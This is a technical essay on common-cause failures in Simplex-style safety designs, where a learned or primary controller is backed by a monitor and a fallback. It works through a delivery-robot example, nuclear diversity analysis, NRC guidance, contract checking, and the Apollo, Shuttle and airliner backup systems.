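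In May 1997, American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, went through a series of stalls and rolled violently. A monitor on the aircraft was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The measured rates were real, but the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor was working as specified, so one that implemented the specification perfectly would also have triggered the reset.

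Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers should not call such a rule perfect or imperfect. It is a model of the outside world that fits some situations better than others, so engineers should estimate how often it is right. The same approach works for A_F if engineers separate false assumptions from bugs:

P(both fail) ≤ P(primary fails and A_F is false) + p_A × P(fallback's program is imperfect)

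In the running example, the first term, for joint assumption failures, is 80 in 100,000 missions. If the primary fails in 1 mission in 100 and the program has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the second term adds 10, for a total of 90. A proof that made imperfection ten times less likely would reduce the total to 81, while halving the joint assumption failures would reduce it to 50. Engineers can justify multiplying the probabilities for bugs, but they have to find the rate of joint assumption failures another way.

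### Two lines of evidence with one doubtful assumption

An assessor can try to make up for doubtful evidence by adding a second, separate line of evidence for the same claim. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. One leg might be a set of tests and the other a mathematical proof, in the hope that one will still support the claim if the other is flawed. *Multi-legged arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) compares the legs to the channels of a redundant system. If both legs rest on the same doubtful assumption, the second adds less confidence than it seems to.

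Suppose the argument that a braking fallback will stop the car in time has two legs, 3,000 successful stops in a simulator and a proof. An assessor thinks each leg has a 10% chance of being flawed. If these doubts were independent, the chance that both legs are flawed would be only 1%. But the simulator and the proof both assume a friction coefficient of at least 0.5, and doubt about that number accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points for each leg. The chance that both legs are flawed is then just over 8%, so adding the proof reduces the assessor's doubt only from 10% to about 8%.

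A less rigorous second leg could help more. If the engineers instead test the brakes on real winter roads, the assessor might give the tests a 20% chance of being flawed, perhaps because there were so few. If the reasons for this doubt are unrelated to the friction value in the simulator, the probability that both legs are flawed falls to 2%.

Doubts combine differently when a claim needs two statements to be true at once, as Littlewood and Rushby's product does. They cite a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is below 1 in 10,000, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that both channels fail together on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. This holds even if the two doubts are closely related,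 because the probability that at least one statement is wrong can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that each is wrong. The assessor still has to count a false A_F as an imperfection when judging p_B, and 90% confidence in so small a p_B would be unreasonable for a car that will meet ice.

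## Checking a design for shared assumptions

Before engineers can estimate how often one event defeats both controllers, they have to find out what the controllers share. They can go through a design in five steps:

1. List what the primary, the monitor and the fallback each need to be true.
2. Trace each statement to its source, such as a sensor, a parameter, a dataset or a requirement.
3. Mark every source that more than one component relies on.
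4. Name events that would make each source wrong.
5. Simulate each event and see whether the fallback still keeps the system safe.

### A delivery robot on the pavement

Suppose a delivery robot drives along pavements at 2 metres per second. A learned planner steers it. When an obstacle is 1.6 metres away, a monitor hands control to a fallback, which brakes the robot to a standstill. The planner and the monitor both use a depth camera, which measures distance with infrared light. One computer runs all three programs. The robot travels 0.4 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds, then 1 metre while braking at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops 0.2 metres from the obstacle.

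The planner depends on the camera detecting obstacles, the wheel sensors giving the right speed, and the streets resembling those in its training recordings. The monitor depends on the same camera and wheel sensors, and on the right figure for braking. The fallback depends on the brakes achieving that figure and on the robot stopping somewhere it can safely stand. This last assumption is easy to leave off the list because it concerns the street rather than the robot.

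Tracing these statements to their sources reveals more shared assumptions than the lists show. The planner learned in a simulator how late it can brake, and the simulator's braking figure came from the same test on dry, level paving that the monitor and fallback rely on. The wheel sensors count turns, so any component that uses the speed also relies on a tyre radius in a settings file. The assumption that the robot can stop anywhere comes from a requirement to stay on pavements, and the company recorded its training data only on pavements because of the same requirement.

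The table shows one event for each source. The planner keeps driving towards an obstacle in every case, and the speeds follow from the stopping formula.

| Source | Who relies on it | Event that makes it wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | Planner, monitor | The camera sees through a closed glass door | No handover; the robot hits the door at 2 m/s |
| Brake test | Planner, monitor, fallback | Frost halves the deceleration | The robot brakes at 1.6 m and hits the obstacle at 1.3 m/s |
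| Tyre radius | Planner, monitor | A mechanic fits tyres that are 10% larger | The robot is faster than it calculates and hits the obstacle at 0.4 m/s |
| Requirement to stay on pavements | Planner, fallback | Roadworks force a detour over a tram line | The planner heads for a signal post, and the fallback stops the robot on the track |
| Training recordings | Planner | Unfamiliar scaffolding confuses the planner | The robot stops 0.2 m short |

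A shared source can be harmless. If the mechanic fitted smaller tyres, the robot would overestimate its speed and brake early. The simulation in the last step is meant to separate these cases from the dangerous ones.

Engineers also need to mark, for each event, every source it affects, because one event can falsify assumptions that have no common source. Frost can fog the camera as well as make the pavement slippery. A designer who considered only the slippery pavement might move the handover to 2.6 metres, which is enough distance to stop on frost, but that would not help if the fogged camera could see only 2 metres ahead.

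Testing combinations of conditions takes time. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann at NASA's Ames Research Center, covers an aircraft that taxis by camera. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so testing six conditions at five levels each would mean 15,625 combinations and more than a month of simulation. Their software therefore uses the results of earlier runs to choose each new one, and concentrates on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. They also examined where on the runway the training images came from. The images covered ordinary taxiing from one end, but not entry halfway along. A gap like this belongs in the table beside "training recordings".

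### Methods for cars and aircraft

Several industries already require engineers to search for common causes of failure, although these searches mostly cover faults. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, includes dependent failure analysis. This covers common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which a fault in one component makes another fail. Where a safety argument relies on two components being independent, engineers look for links between them, such as a shared power supply, a shared input signal, identical parts or heat that reaches both. They must then either show that each link cannot cause a safety requirement to be violated or change the design.

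A team that borrowed this method for the delivery robot would find the shared camera but could easily miss the frost, because ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and the robot's brakes work as designed on a frosty pavement. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example when conditions exceed what a sensor can handle. If different people apply the two standards, someone still has to check whether one condition defeats both controllers.

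In civil aviation, the guideline ARP4761A includes common mode analysis. Analysts start from a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could combine to cause an accident. If an accident requires two failures together, they normally multiply the two probabilities, and they use common mode analysis to check whether the failures are independent enough to allow this. They look for possible links in design, manufacture, maintenance and surroundings. A shared specification counts as a link, so analysts can find a false statement in a requirement this way if someone asks whether the statement is true. A related method, particular risks analysis, starts from outside events such as hail or a burst tyre and follows their effects through the aircraft. This resembles the fourth step above, but analysts use it mainly to look for damage.

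### Assuming the failure without guessing its cause

The American nuclear industry has a method that does not require engineers to think of the cause of a shared failure. Preckshot described it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1994, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*. A reactor has four layers of instrumentation, and all of them depend on sensors. The layers are the control system that runs the reactor, the trip system that shuts it down, a system that starts emergency cooling, and the operators' displays and controls.

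Engineers divide the equipment into blocks, such as single computers, chosen so that a fault inside one block does not spread to others. They then assume that a block and all its identical copies fail at the same moment, with their outputs at the most harmful credible values, and that the remaining blocks respond correctly to these wrong signals. Under these assumptions, they recalculate every accident in the plant's safety analysis and check that radiation doses stay within the legal limit and that the containment holds. For milder events expected during the plant's lifetime, the dose may reach only a tenth of that limit. They repeat the calculation for each set of identical blocks. The method does not require engineers to list every software error individually, which Preckshot considers impossible.

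For the delivery robot, the most harmful credible output of the depth camera is a clear path. If engineers assume the camera shows a clear path while a person steps in front of the robot, they find that the monitor never hands control to the fallback. They can find the weakness behind the glass-door accident this way without thinking of glass. The problem with frost is harder to find with this method because no block has failed. Engineers could extend the method by treating every source in their table as a block. They would then assume, for example, that the braking figure is wrong by the largest credible amount in every program that uses it.

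Preckshot decides whether two blocks count as different by comparing them on six kinds of diversity, and ranks the ways of achieving each kind. For each kind, the table gives the most effective way and what the delivery robot has.

| Diversity | Most effective form | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | All programs are digital |
| Equipment | Different makers with fundamentally different designs | One computer |
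| Functional | Different physical mechanisms, such as inserting control rods and adding boron | Steering and braking, through the same tyres |
| Human | Different companies | One company |
| Signal | Different quantities measured through different physical effects, such as pressure and neutron flux | One camera for planner and monitor |
| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | A neural network and a simple braking rule |

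The rankings help engineers avoid paying for differences that have little effect. Using a different programming language ranks last among the forms of software diversity, which fits Ron and colleagues' later finding that programs in different languages often failed on the same inputs. Buying from two makers may achieve nothing if both resell the same circuit board. Preckshot also warns that a company with little nuclear experience may provide diversity but also make many basic errors.

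Most of these differences would not help on frost, because a second braking program from another company, running on another computer, would still need the same grip. Functional diversity would help only if the second mechanism could work without that grip.

Of the failures Preckshot describes, the closest to false assumptions are those in which sensors give misleading readings because an accident has changed how they respond or because events happen in an unexpected order. Schiaparelli, which swung faster than its sensor could measure, would fit this class. Since nobody can predict these failures, Preckshot recommends enough signal diversity to detect each serious event in another way. This protects against false assumptions about a measurement, but not about how the plant will respond to a command.

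### The US nuclear regulator's current position

The NRC revised its policy on digital common-cause failures in May 2023. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review applications, builds on the policy's four points:

1. The applicant assesses the facility's layers of defence and their diversity, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
2. The applicant analyses each postulated common-cause failure, using realistic assumptions, an approach based on risk, or both.
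3. The applicant shows that the failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it contributes little to risk. If it does matter and no other measure is adequate, the plant must have a diverse means of protection.
4. The control room has displays and manual controls that the same failure is unlikely to affect, unless the plant achieves equal safety in another way.

The 1993 policy, which Preckshot quotes, required a diverse means whenever a postulated failure could disable a safety function. An applicant can now avoid this requirement by showing that the risk is low. This saves effort on failures that pose little risk, but the applicant may need to estimate the probability of the common-cause failure, which traditional design analysis cannot predict, according to the NRC's own guidance.

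This guidance uses "common-cause failure" only for failures that result from a hidden design defect in hardware or software. That definition covers badly designed parts, and the guidance also lists identical requirements as a possible weakness, so a reviewer could use it to question a specification like the one for Ariane 501. The guidance does not directly cover a physical event that defeats two sound designs. A separate NRC design rule covers such events by requiring that natural phenomena and accident conditions not disable redundant protection channels. Reviewers therefore need both documents to check for design defects and physical events, which engineers would list in one table.

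The NRC's requirements and guidance on common-cause failures are still changing. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed a binding requirement that safety system designs address common-cause failures that could defeat those systems. The industry standard's clause covers any source of such failures, so it is broader than the staff guidance. In March 2026, the NRC released two draft volumes of *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026). According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), an AI-assisted news report from November, the NRC also wants to remove wording that plant owners may have read as a ban on digital changes to reactor protection systems.

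### Contracts that a tool can check

When several teams each write their own list, the lists may not fit together. If the teams write them as assume–guarantee contracts, a computer can check this. Each contract promises that a guarantee G holds as long as an assumption A has held so far. For a system with several components, the tool tries to prove two things:

assumptions about the surroundings + guarantees of the other components → A, for each component

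assumptions about the surroundings + all guarantees → the system is safe

The tool translates the contracts into logical formulas and searches for values that satisfy everything on the left side but violate the right side. If it proves that no such values exist, the contracts fit together. If it finds some, it shows them to the engineer as a counterexample.

Suppose the delivery robot's camera guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres. The monitor guarantees that it hands over control before the estimated distance to the obstacle falls below 1.6 metres, and the fallback assumes at least 1.4 metres of real distance. The shortest possible real distance at handover is 1.5 metres, so the contracts are compatible. If the company buys a cheaper camera with an error of up to 0.3 metres, the tool reports a counterexample in which the estimated distance is 1.6 metres but the real distance is only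 1.3 metres.

Contracts can also help engineers identify shared assumptions. Engineers can delete one assumption, such as "the tyre radius is correct", and run the check again. Every guarantee that the tool can no longer prove depended on that assumption. For a large design, this is more reliable than comparing lists of assumptions by eye.

The check can only use what someone has written down. Suppose the contracts state that the robot weighs 40 kilograms and its brakes apply 80 newtons. The model divides force by mass to get a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and every check passes. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels about half of that deceleration, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.3 metres per second, as it did on frost. The tool cannot find this counterexample because the model contains no slopes. An engineer who traced the braking figure to its source would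 be more likely to notice the omission, because the brake test took place on level paving.

### The Collins Aerospace taxiing system

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, used contracts for a system that taxis an aircraft by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, much as in the study by Chakraborty and colleagues. The engineers described the whole architecture in a modelling language and used a tool called AGREE to check the contracts between its parts.

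The safety argument does not require the network to be right. Three monitors make their own estimates of the aircraft's position. One adds up velocities from GPS, one finds the centreline in camera images with conventional image processing, and one adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. The system uses the estimate with the highest confidence to decide whether the aircraft should continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops.

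To provoke failures, Cofer's team used badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. He gives no failure rates, so the tests are evidence that the design can work outside the network's training conditions, but not of how often it does. The tests also suited the design, because a change in light can mislead a network but does not affect GPS or inertial sensors.

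A different error could affect all three monitors, because they correct one another. The image monitor's estimate resets the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If the image monitor mistakes a line 8 metres to the side for the centreline, the reset makes the GPS monitor's position 8 metres wrong too, and accurate velocity measurements don't correct it. If GPS and the camera then become unavailable, the inertial monitor starts with the same error.

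Whether a contract check would expose this depends on how the contract is worded. If the image monitor's contract guarantees an error of at most 1 metre if the monitor has found the right line, the tool cannot prove anything about the other two monitors without that condition. If an engineer wrote only "the error is at most 1 metre", the check would pass and nobody would see that three different sensors depend on one line on the ground.

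### What a Simplex safety case should examine

A checklist can help engineers record assumptions they would otherwise leave out. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) give one for Simplex in their position paper, *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*. They argue that safety-critical systems should predict the plant's behaviour with several small models, each valid in stated conditions, instead of one large model. They would use these models in the primary controller of a Simplex design, whose safety case would then have to examine shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing, memory and failure modes. It would also have to show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe. Elsewhere in the paper, they add shared preprocessing, data and software tools.

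This list would improve the check of the delivery robot, because the table used in that check has no row for the computer. If the planner's workload delayed the monitor by 0.1 seconds, the robot would travel another 0.2 metres and use up its margin. A difficult street could cause both the planner's mistake and the extra workload.

The list omits physical parameters and requirements, which caused three of the four accidents in the table. Spotorno and colleagues do consider such changes in a test they propose for their own design, in which a car with unfamiliar tyres drives onto a slippery surface. They present no experiments, and they say that splitting a model into parts does not prove the parts independent under ISO 26262. To check for independence, they propose a dependent failure analysis and tests in which engineers inject common-cause faults.

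### Fault injection and the simulator's own assumptions

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault and watch how the system responds. They might freeze a sensor reading, delay a message or shut down a processor that both controllers use. This works well for testing shared components, but to test a shared assumption, engineers often have to leave every component intact and change the surroundings, for example by making the simulated pavement slippery.

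This is easy to get wrong. Suppose the simulator, the monitor and the fallback all read the braking figure from one settings file. An engineer who wants to test frost changes it from 2 to 1. The simulated robot now needs twice the distance to stop, but the monitor reads the new figure too and hands over at 2.6 metres, so the robot stops in time and the test passes. On real frost, the file still contains 2, so the monitor hands over too late and the robot hits the obstacle. The engineer should have changed the figure for the simulated pavement only and left the monitor and fallback at 2.

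A simulator can also contain the mistaken assumption. Many simulators calculate a depth camera's reading as the distance to the nearest surface, including glass, so the simulated robot would detect the glass door and stop. Repeating the test with different doors and lighting would not expose the mistake, because every run would use the same calculation. To reproduce the accident in the table, someone must already know that the real camera sees through glass.

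The wheeled robot that Jäger and colleagues tested had the same problem. It stayed within its limit in a simulator that used the proof's equations, but exceeded the limit by metres on real ground with the same settings.

Engineers should therefore give the simulator its own column in the table of sources. If the simulator and both controllers take a number from the same test, simulated success is no evidence that the number is right, and engineers need a measurement from another source. For the delivery robot, they could have it stop twenty times on real frost, drive it slowly towards a real glass door, and check its wheel speed with a stopwatch over a measured distance. These tests would take a few days, and each could show that a number used in every simulated run is wrong.

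## Building a fallback on different assumptions

Once engineers have found an assumption that both controllers depend on, they can redesign the fallback to work without it. For example, the delivery robot could carry an ultrasonic sensor, which measures distance with sound and detects the glass door that the depth camera misses. Each such change adds weight, reduces performance or causes more false alarms, and the two controllers still share other assumptions.

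### Sensing in a different way

With both sensors fitted, the monitor can brake when either one reports an obstacle, so the robot hits the door only if both miss it. But a false alarm from either sensor also stops the robot. If, in 20 hours, the camera gives one false alarm and the ultrasonic sensor gives four, needless stops rise from one to five. The sensors also still share a battery, and ice can coat both.

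A second sensor can remove an assumption even if it measures the same quantity. The Apollo lunar module had two guidance systems that both measured rotation and acceleration. The primary system kept its instruments on a platform held by three gimbals, pivoted rings that let the platform keep its direction while the spacecraft turned. In some orientations, two of the pivots line up and the platform can't hold its direction through every rotation (gimbal lock). The fallback, the Abort Guidance System (AGS), had its instruments fixed to the spacecraft's frame, and its computer calculated orientation from the measured rotation. *Apollo Experience Report* (Kurten, 1975) explains that NASA wanted a reference that worked in every orientation in case the primary's platform locked.

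The AGS therefore worked in any orientation, as long as the spacecraft's rotation stayed within its instruments' range. NASA required it to maintain its attitude reference at rotation rates up to 25 degrees per second. A similar assumption about rotation later failed on Schiaparelli.

The AGS had its own computer, with 4,096 words of memory, and its own flight program, which the contractor TRW specified. However, it normally took its starting orientation, position and velocity from the primary. If the primary's velocity was wrong by 5 metres per second at the transfer, the AGS's position would be wrong by roughly 3 kilometres ten minutes later, however good its own instruments were. But the AGS did its own calculations after the transfer, so a later failure of the primary could not corrupt it. The AGS could also get starting values from other sources. *AGS PandI Spec*, a specification for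 the system, lists alignment on the lunar surface and to the spacecraft's own axes, and the crew could enter rendezvous radar readings by hand.

### A weaker model or a smaller task

To allow for frost, the delivery robot's designers can assume half the braking deceleration and accept earlier handovers to the fallback. They can also choose a control method that requires fewer parameters. For example, a method that adjusts the braking based on measured deceleration does not need the robot's mass.

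*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a paper for Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, suggests giving the second program a different control law that achieves the same result, or writing it specifically for degraded operation. The paper also mentions the cheaper option of running an older version of the software beside the newest one. This makes sense only if the update improved performance and did not fix a safety problem. An old version protects against bugs in the update, but its developers wrote it for the same plant, so it probably shares most of the new version's physical assumptions.

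A fallback with a smaller task can often work with weaker assumptions. NASA required the AGS only to bring the crew back to orbit, not to complete a landing. In the first design, a simple programmer would have steered the ascent with a stored sequence of pitch angles, chosen according to the time of the abort. It would not have needed to know where the spacecraft was.

In 1964 NASA decided that the lunar module had to be able to reach the command module without outside information. The programmer could not do this, so the designers replaced it with a general-purpose computer that weighed 14.8 kilograms and, according to Grumman's *Apollo News Reference*, used 96 watts. To navigate, the new computer needed a starting position and velocity, so the designers added a data connection from the primary system. Making the fallback more capable thus gave the two systems a new shared source of data.

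### Different data

Engineers can train a learned fallback on data from other places, seasons or sensors so that it doesn't share the gaps in the primary's data. For a conventional fallback, they can measure the plant again. If the delivery robot's planner was trained with a braking figure from dry paving, they could get the fallback's figure from a separate test on wet and frosty streets.

Dividing one dataset between the primary controller and its fallback is not enough, since separate training data did not reduce joint errors in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments. Engineers who want fewer joint errors need additional data. Even then, both systems remain untrained on any road that neither dataset contains.

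Ashmore and colleagues use "data diversity" in a different sense, to mean feeding different inputs to copies of one program, such as readings from sensors at different points on an aircraft. This can help when only a rare pattern of digits triggers a bug, because the copies are unlikely to receive that pattern at the same time. It does not help against conditions that every working sensor measures correctly. They describe a military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft kept flying on momentum and mechanical control, the pilot noticed nothing, and engineers discovered the failure only from the detailed recordings of a weapons test.

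### Separate requirements and the Space Shuttle's backup

During ascent and descent, four of the Space Shuttle's computers ran the same primary program, so one programming error could affect all four. NASA at first planned no backup, according to its *Space Shuttle Avionics System*. A review panel objected before the early landing tests. Chevers recalls in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that the panel was worried about the complicated synchronisation of the computers and the lack of any direct manual control.

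Humphrey and Price's *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System* describes three options NASA had. NASA could add more redundancy inside the primary, commission a complete second version of the software from an isolated team, or commission a reduced version from a "semi-isolated" one. Engineers believed they had already taken every practical measure inside the primary, and a complete second version would have cost too much and duplicated functions that a backup does not need. NASA chose the reduced version, which became the Backup Flight System. A contractor in a different location from the primary's developed it, with its own operating system, to run on the Shuttle's fifth computer.

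The backup had separate code but shared much else with the primary system. The fifth computer was identical to the other four. When the crew engaged the backup, a manual switch gave it control of the same data buses, sensors, actuators and displays. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes the Shuttle's software as written in HAL/S. Both programs were therefore probably written in that language, and an error in its compiler could have affected both.

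The requirements were not independent either. The backup's developers started about two years after the primary's and reviewed all the primary's requirements and change requests to decide which applied. A false statement about how the Shuttle would fly could have passed from the primary to the backup this way.

To save money, the developers also reused the primary's test data. In one test case the two programs agreed very closely, but both were wrong. Chevers writes that the error would not have had a major effect on the flight but showed the danger of not doing a fully independent analysis. The test scenarios also came from the primary, although the backup would take over only after a massive failure of the primary, possibly from a very unusual state. The team therefore devised about 100 stress cases and combined them into 37 tests. All but a few succeeded, and Chevers attributes the failures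 to mistakes in procedure or misunderstandings of what the test was for.

The backup had to follow the flight closely so that it could take over at any time. It received a small amount of data from the primary computers but sent them none. It voted on the values from the different primary computers and then checked that the result was plausible. The vote could reject one broken computer but could not detect the shared software errors that the backup was meant to protect against. For those, the backup had only its plausibility checks and its own limits on when data should arrive. The timing limits came into play a few hours before the first planned orbital launch, when the backup failed to synchronise with the primary because of a timing error in the primary.

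To have truly separate requirements, the fallback's team would have to start from the hazard, such as the robot hitting a person, and make its own measurements of the plant. This separation is hard to maintain. Ashmore and colleagues report that Boeing had separate teams write flight-control software for the 7J7, whose system led to the 777's, but the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence.

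### Separate computers, power and actuators

Airbus and Boeing both built dissimilar flight-control computers, but the dissimilarity addresses different faults in each design. Ashmore and colleagues describe both designs, drawing on papers by engineers who worked on them.

The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer, made by different companies and using different processors. Each computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel that run different software, so there are four programs in all. If the two channels' outputs differ by more than a threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. This protects against broken hardware, a design flaw in one type of processor and a bug in one program. During the first 1.5 million flight hours, one aircraft lost both computers of one type because the air conditioning failed and a batch of components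 could not tolerate the temperatures they were required to withstand. The other type took over. Dissimilar computers could not help on flight 888T because the false readings came from the sensors.

The Boeing 777 has three identical primary flight computers. Each contains three computing lanes, one with an Intel processor, one with a Motorola and one with an AMD, and each processor needs its own compiler. Different teams wrote the lanes' software, but in the same language, and Ashmore and colleagues attribute most of the dissimilarity to the hardware and compilers. The design therefore protects mainly against flaws in a processor or a compiler. A mistake in the common requirements would affect all nine lanes.

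NASA's current advice does not favour any particular design. In *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems*, Hodson, Loveless and colleagues (2024) ask designers to divide the electronics into fault containment regions. A region is a set of components that one fault could disable because they share hardware such as a power supply, and any number of failures inside it counts as one. If the spacecraft must survive f failures, functions whose combined loss could kill the crew have to be spread across at least f + 1 regions.

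Regions can still fail together. Hodson and colleagues list four common sources of joint failure: shared software, including compilers; shared hardware designs or manufacturing; shared physical space; and shared external resources, such as power or a clock signal. They want designers to present these sources at the preliminary design review, before building anything. Their guidance focuses on physical faults in hardware, so a team that follows it still has to look for false assumptions about the plant. They also note a NASA rule that emergency systems, such as launch abort, do not count towards the required failure tolerance, so designers cannot use a last-resort fallback to excuse a weak primary.

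A wheelchair prototype illustrates how two computers can belong to one region. *AVD* (Chandra, Thareja and George, 2026) describes a scaled-down test vehicle that a remote operator drives over the internet. A Raspberry Pi handles the cameras, the lidar and the operator's commands, and a separate microcontroller drives the motors. The Raspberry Pi is supposed to send a signal ten times a second. If five signals in a row are missing, the microcontroller should put the drive in neutral, then apply the brake a second later.

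This protects against a crash of the Raspberry Pi's software, but the two computers share power and wiring. The specification includes separate supplies for the computers and the motors, to stop a surge of motor current from disrupting the electronics, but these have not been built. The emergency-stop button also works through the microcontroller, so neither the button nor the missing-signal rule would help if the microcontroller froze with the motors on. Chandra and colleagues call this a gap in the design and say they have not tested most of the fault responses. They did record one useful failure, in which vibration cut off the inertial sensor while the lidar and cameras kept working. They note that this one event does not establish that the sensors fail independently, because the sensors share power and a computer.

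### Synergistic Simplex and the exchange of information

Strict separation has a cost in performance, because a fallback that ignores everything the primary knows has to be cautious. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the two sides exchange information. Their design extends Perception Simplex, in which a learned system drives a car and a simple lidar program watches for obstacles that it misses. The lidar program does not identify objects. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

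y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, an obstacle 25 metres away would have to be at least 0.6 metres tall. This limit determines how fast the car can travel and still be sure of stopping. Perception Simplex does not know where the lanes are, so it may brake to a standstill for a vehicle parked beside the car's path.

Synergistic Simplex adds connections in both directions between the learned driver and the safety program. When the learned driver's command is unsafe, the safety program sends the obstacle's location to the learned driver, which can then plan again. The car follows the new plan only if it passes the safety program's check, and otherwise brakes. The safety proof still holds with this connection because the car never follows an unchecked plan.

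The other connection gives the safety program the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away.

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane connection in a driving simulator, running each combination of design and obstacle ten times. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road.

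| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The car did not hit the obstacle in the next lane under any design. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither safety design finished the route, because each run ended when the car stopped. The learned driver in this simulator could not take obstacle locations as input, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning separately, using a different planner in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

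The exchange clearly reduces unnecessary braking. To see its effect on independence, suppose that the learned system misses an obstacle and also gets the lane wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error alone causes unsafe driving, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety program. Bansal and colleagues derive these probabilities of unsafe behaviour:

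Perception Simplex: f₁

Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)

Learned driver alone: f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁)

With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, the results are 10%, 46% and 82%. If every lane error misled the safety program (f₃ = 1), Synergistic Simplex would be no safer than the learned driver alone in this situation. For example, the learned system might follow old markings at roadworks and wrongly conclude that a stopped truck is in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake for the truck, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle.

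Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal. They also point out that both designs guarantee safety only against errors in obstacle detection, and that a car with wrong lane information is in danger anyway. Whether the risk is marginal depends on how often the two errors coincide. Suppose obstacle detection fails in 1,000 of 100,000 missions and lane detection in 100. If the failures are independent, they coincide in about one mission, and the exchange adds less than one dangerous mission. If 80 of the lane failures coincide with obstacle failures, the exchange adds about 29 dangerous missions.

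The proof does not exclude such coincidences. Bansal and colleagues call two functions independent if neither uses the other's output, directly or indirectly. Lane detection and obstacle detection meet this definition although they use the same sensors, and in the tested car one learned model produces both. Low sun could hide the truck and the lane markings at once. Bansal and colleagues do prove that the safety program must not use the output of any function that obstacle detection depends on, because one error could then defeat both the safety program and obstacle detection. An error in a preprocessing program that feeds both lane and obstacle detection could do the same indirectly, but the definition would still count those two functions as independent.

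The simulations measured the benefit of the exchange but not this risk, because they assumed correct lane estimates and working sensors, and the main tests took place in clear daylight. A designer could keep much of the benefit with less dependence by making the system brake for any obstacle directly on the path predicted from the steering angle, regardless of the lane estimate.

### Objections to diversity

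A second system adds parts, switches and procedures that can fail. On Apollo 10, the lunar module spun wildly while the AGS was in control, just before the crew separated it from its descent stage. Centauri Dreams' *Lunar Landing Backup* (2019) attributes the spin to a mode switch in the wrong setting. Even a harmless AGS failure could end a mission, because NASA's rule was to abort if either guidance system failed. If each system failed independently in 1 mission in 100, about 2 missions in 100 would end early, but only 1 in 10,000 would lose both systems. That is worthwhile for a crew that cannot get home without guidance, but the owner of a delivery robot might reasonably prefer fewer interruptions. Designers can limit the added risk by keeping the interface between the two systems small, as the Shuttle's designers did when they let no data flow from the backup to the primary.

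Two healthy channels can also disagree. The A320's computers therefore tolerate small, brief differences between channels, but a tolerance wide enough to prevent needless disconnections also lets some real errors through. The 777 instead adjusts its three computers to keep their outputs close together, which reduces disagreement but makes each computer's output depend on the others. Hodson and colleagues describe a more general conflict between preventing wrong outputs and keeping the computers running. A pair of computers that stops sending output when the two disagree rarely gives a wrong output, but if each computer fails on 1 flight in 1,000, the pair stops on about 2 in 1,000. A primary controller and its fallback largely avoid this problem because they do not need to agree. Inside the recovery region, for example, the network can steer round an obstacle for which the fallback would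 have braked.

The hardest objection to answer is that spending the money on verifying one channel might do more good. Ashmore and colleagues cite van der Meulen and Revilla's study of more than 36,000 programs, in which the benefit of multiple versions shrank as the versions became more reliable. Ashmore and colleagues also rate eight kinds of protection against different causes of failure. For unusual conditions that persist, such as an aircraft flying upside down, they expect a significant benefit from extensive testing and only a moderate one from software written by separate teams. They stress that these ratings are subjective, but the ratings fit the evidence on false assumptions. If nobody knows how the robot brakes on frost, a week of winter tests will probably achieve more than a second program.

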